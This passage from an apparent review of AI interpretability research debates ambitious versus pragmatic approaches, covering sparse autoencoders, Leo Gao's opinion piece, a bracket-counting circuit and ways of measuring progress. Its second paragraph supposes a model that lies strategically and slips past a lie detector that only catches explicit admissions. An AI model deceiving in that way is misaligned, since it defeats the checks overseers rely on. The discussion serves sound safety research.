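Their argument rests partly on experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 working on these and helped reduce their reconstruction error, but found it hard to tell what the reduction achieved. Perfect reconstruction seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. Friedman and colleagues also found that readability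 did not bring better generalisation.

Good results on a practical task can mislead too. A lie detector could score perfectly by flagging explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", yet miss a model that lies strategically. Google DeepMind gives this example and advises researchers to keep checking whether a task still measures what they care about. It still considers ambitious work one bet among several and wants to judge it by the same practical results.

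Leo Gao (2025), who also led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal opinion piece. He argues that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, and that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working. He compares working without this knowledge to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs again, a repair that can easily fail later.

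The bracket-counting circuit supports this argument on a small scale, because knowing how the model counted revealed a failure that ordinary tests could easily have missed. It also revealed a failure in a different kind of model. But Friedman and colleagues show that a simplified explanation can fail exactly when conditions change. An explanation helps on new inputs only if it includes whatever the model relies on there, and a researcher may not know in advance what that is.

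Gao also thinks the field can measure its progress, for instance with causal scrubbing or a successor. He concedes that every method currently scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of, so he thinks they should use weaker tests for now and move to stronger ones as their methods improve. This is a sensible way to run a research programme, but it means today's scores can't show how far away full understanding is.

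A commenter on Gao's post questioned the goal itself. They argued that reality is very detailed, and that an AI system picks up so much of this detail that no person could hold a full explanation in their head. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. If the goal is only a more reliable answer than other methods give, the commenter didn't see why it should count as ambitious rather than pragmatic. They still wanted ambitious research to continue, partly because it might apply better to very different future systems.

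The two approaches overlap. Google DeepMind lists handcrafted adversarial examples among the tasks that can test understanding, and Gao and colleagues used such examples to test their account of bracket counting. The two groups disagree mainly about whether accounts like this will ever be possible for the most capable models, and about how many researchers should work on them in the meantime.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that the field should judge explanations by what they enable people to do as well as by how well they explain models. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that in practice usefulness will replace explanatory quality as the standard. It argues that methods that examine a model's internals require more resources but have to be judged on the same tasks as methods that use only its inputs and outputs. The research that continues will then be whatever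 scores well on those tasks, whether or not it produces any understanding.

A readable but incomplete explanation risks adding little when the task is something like classifying ordinary text. That risk is smaller when the task is to predict a failure that nobody has seen yet. Someone using only inputs and outputs could also find such a failure by trying many inputs, but would have no particular reason to try a very long list as one of them.
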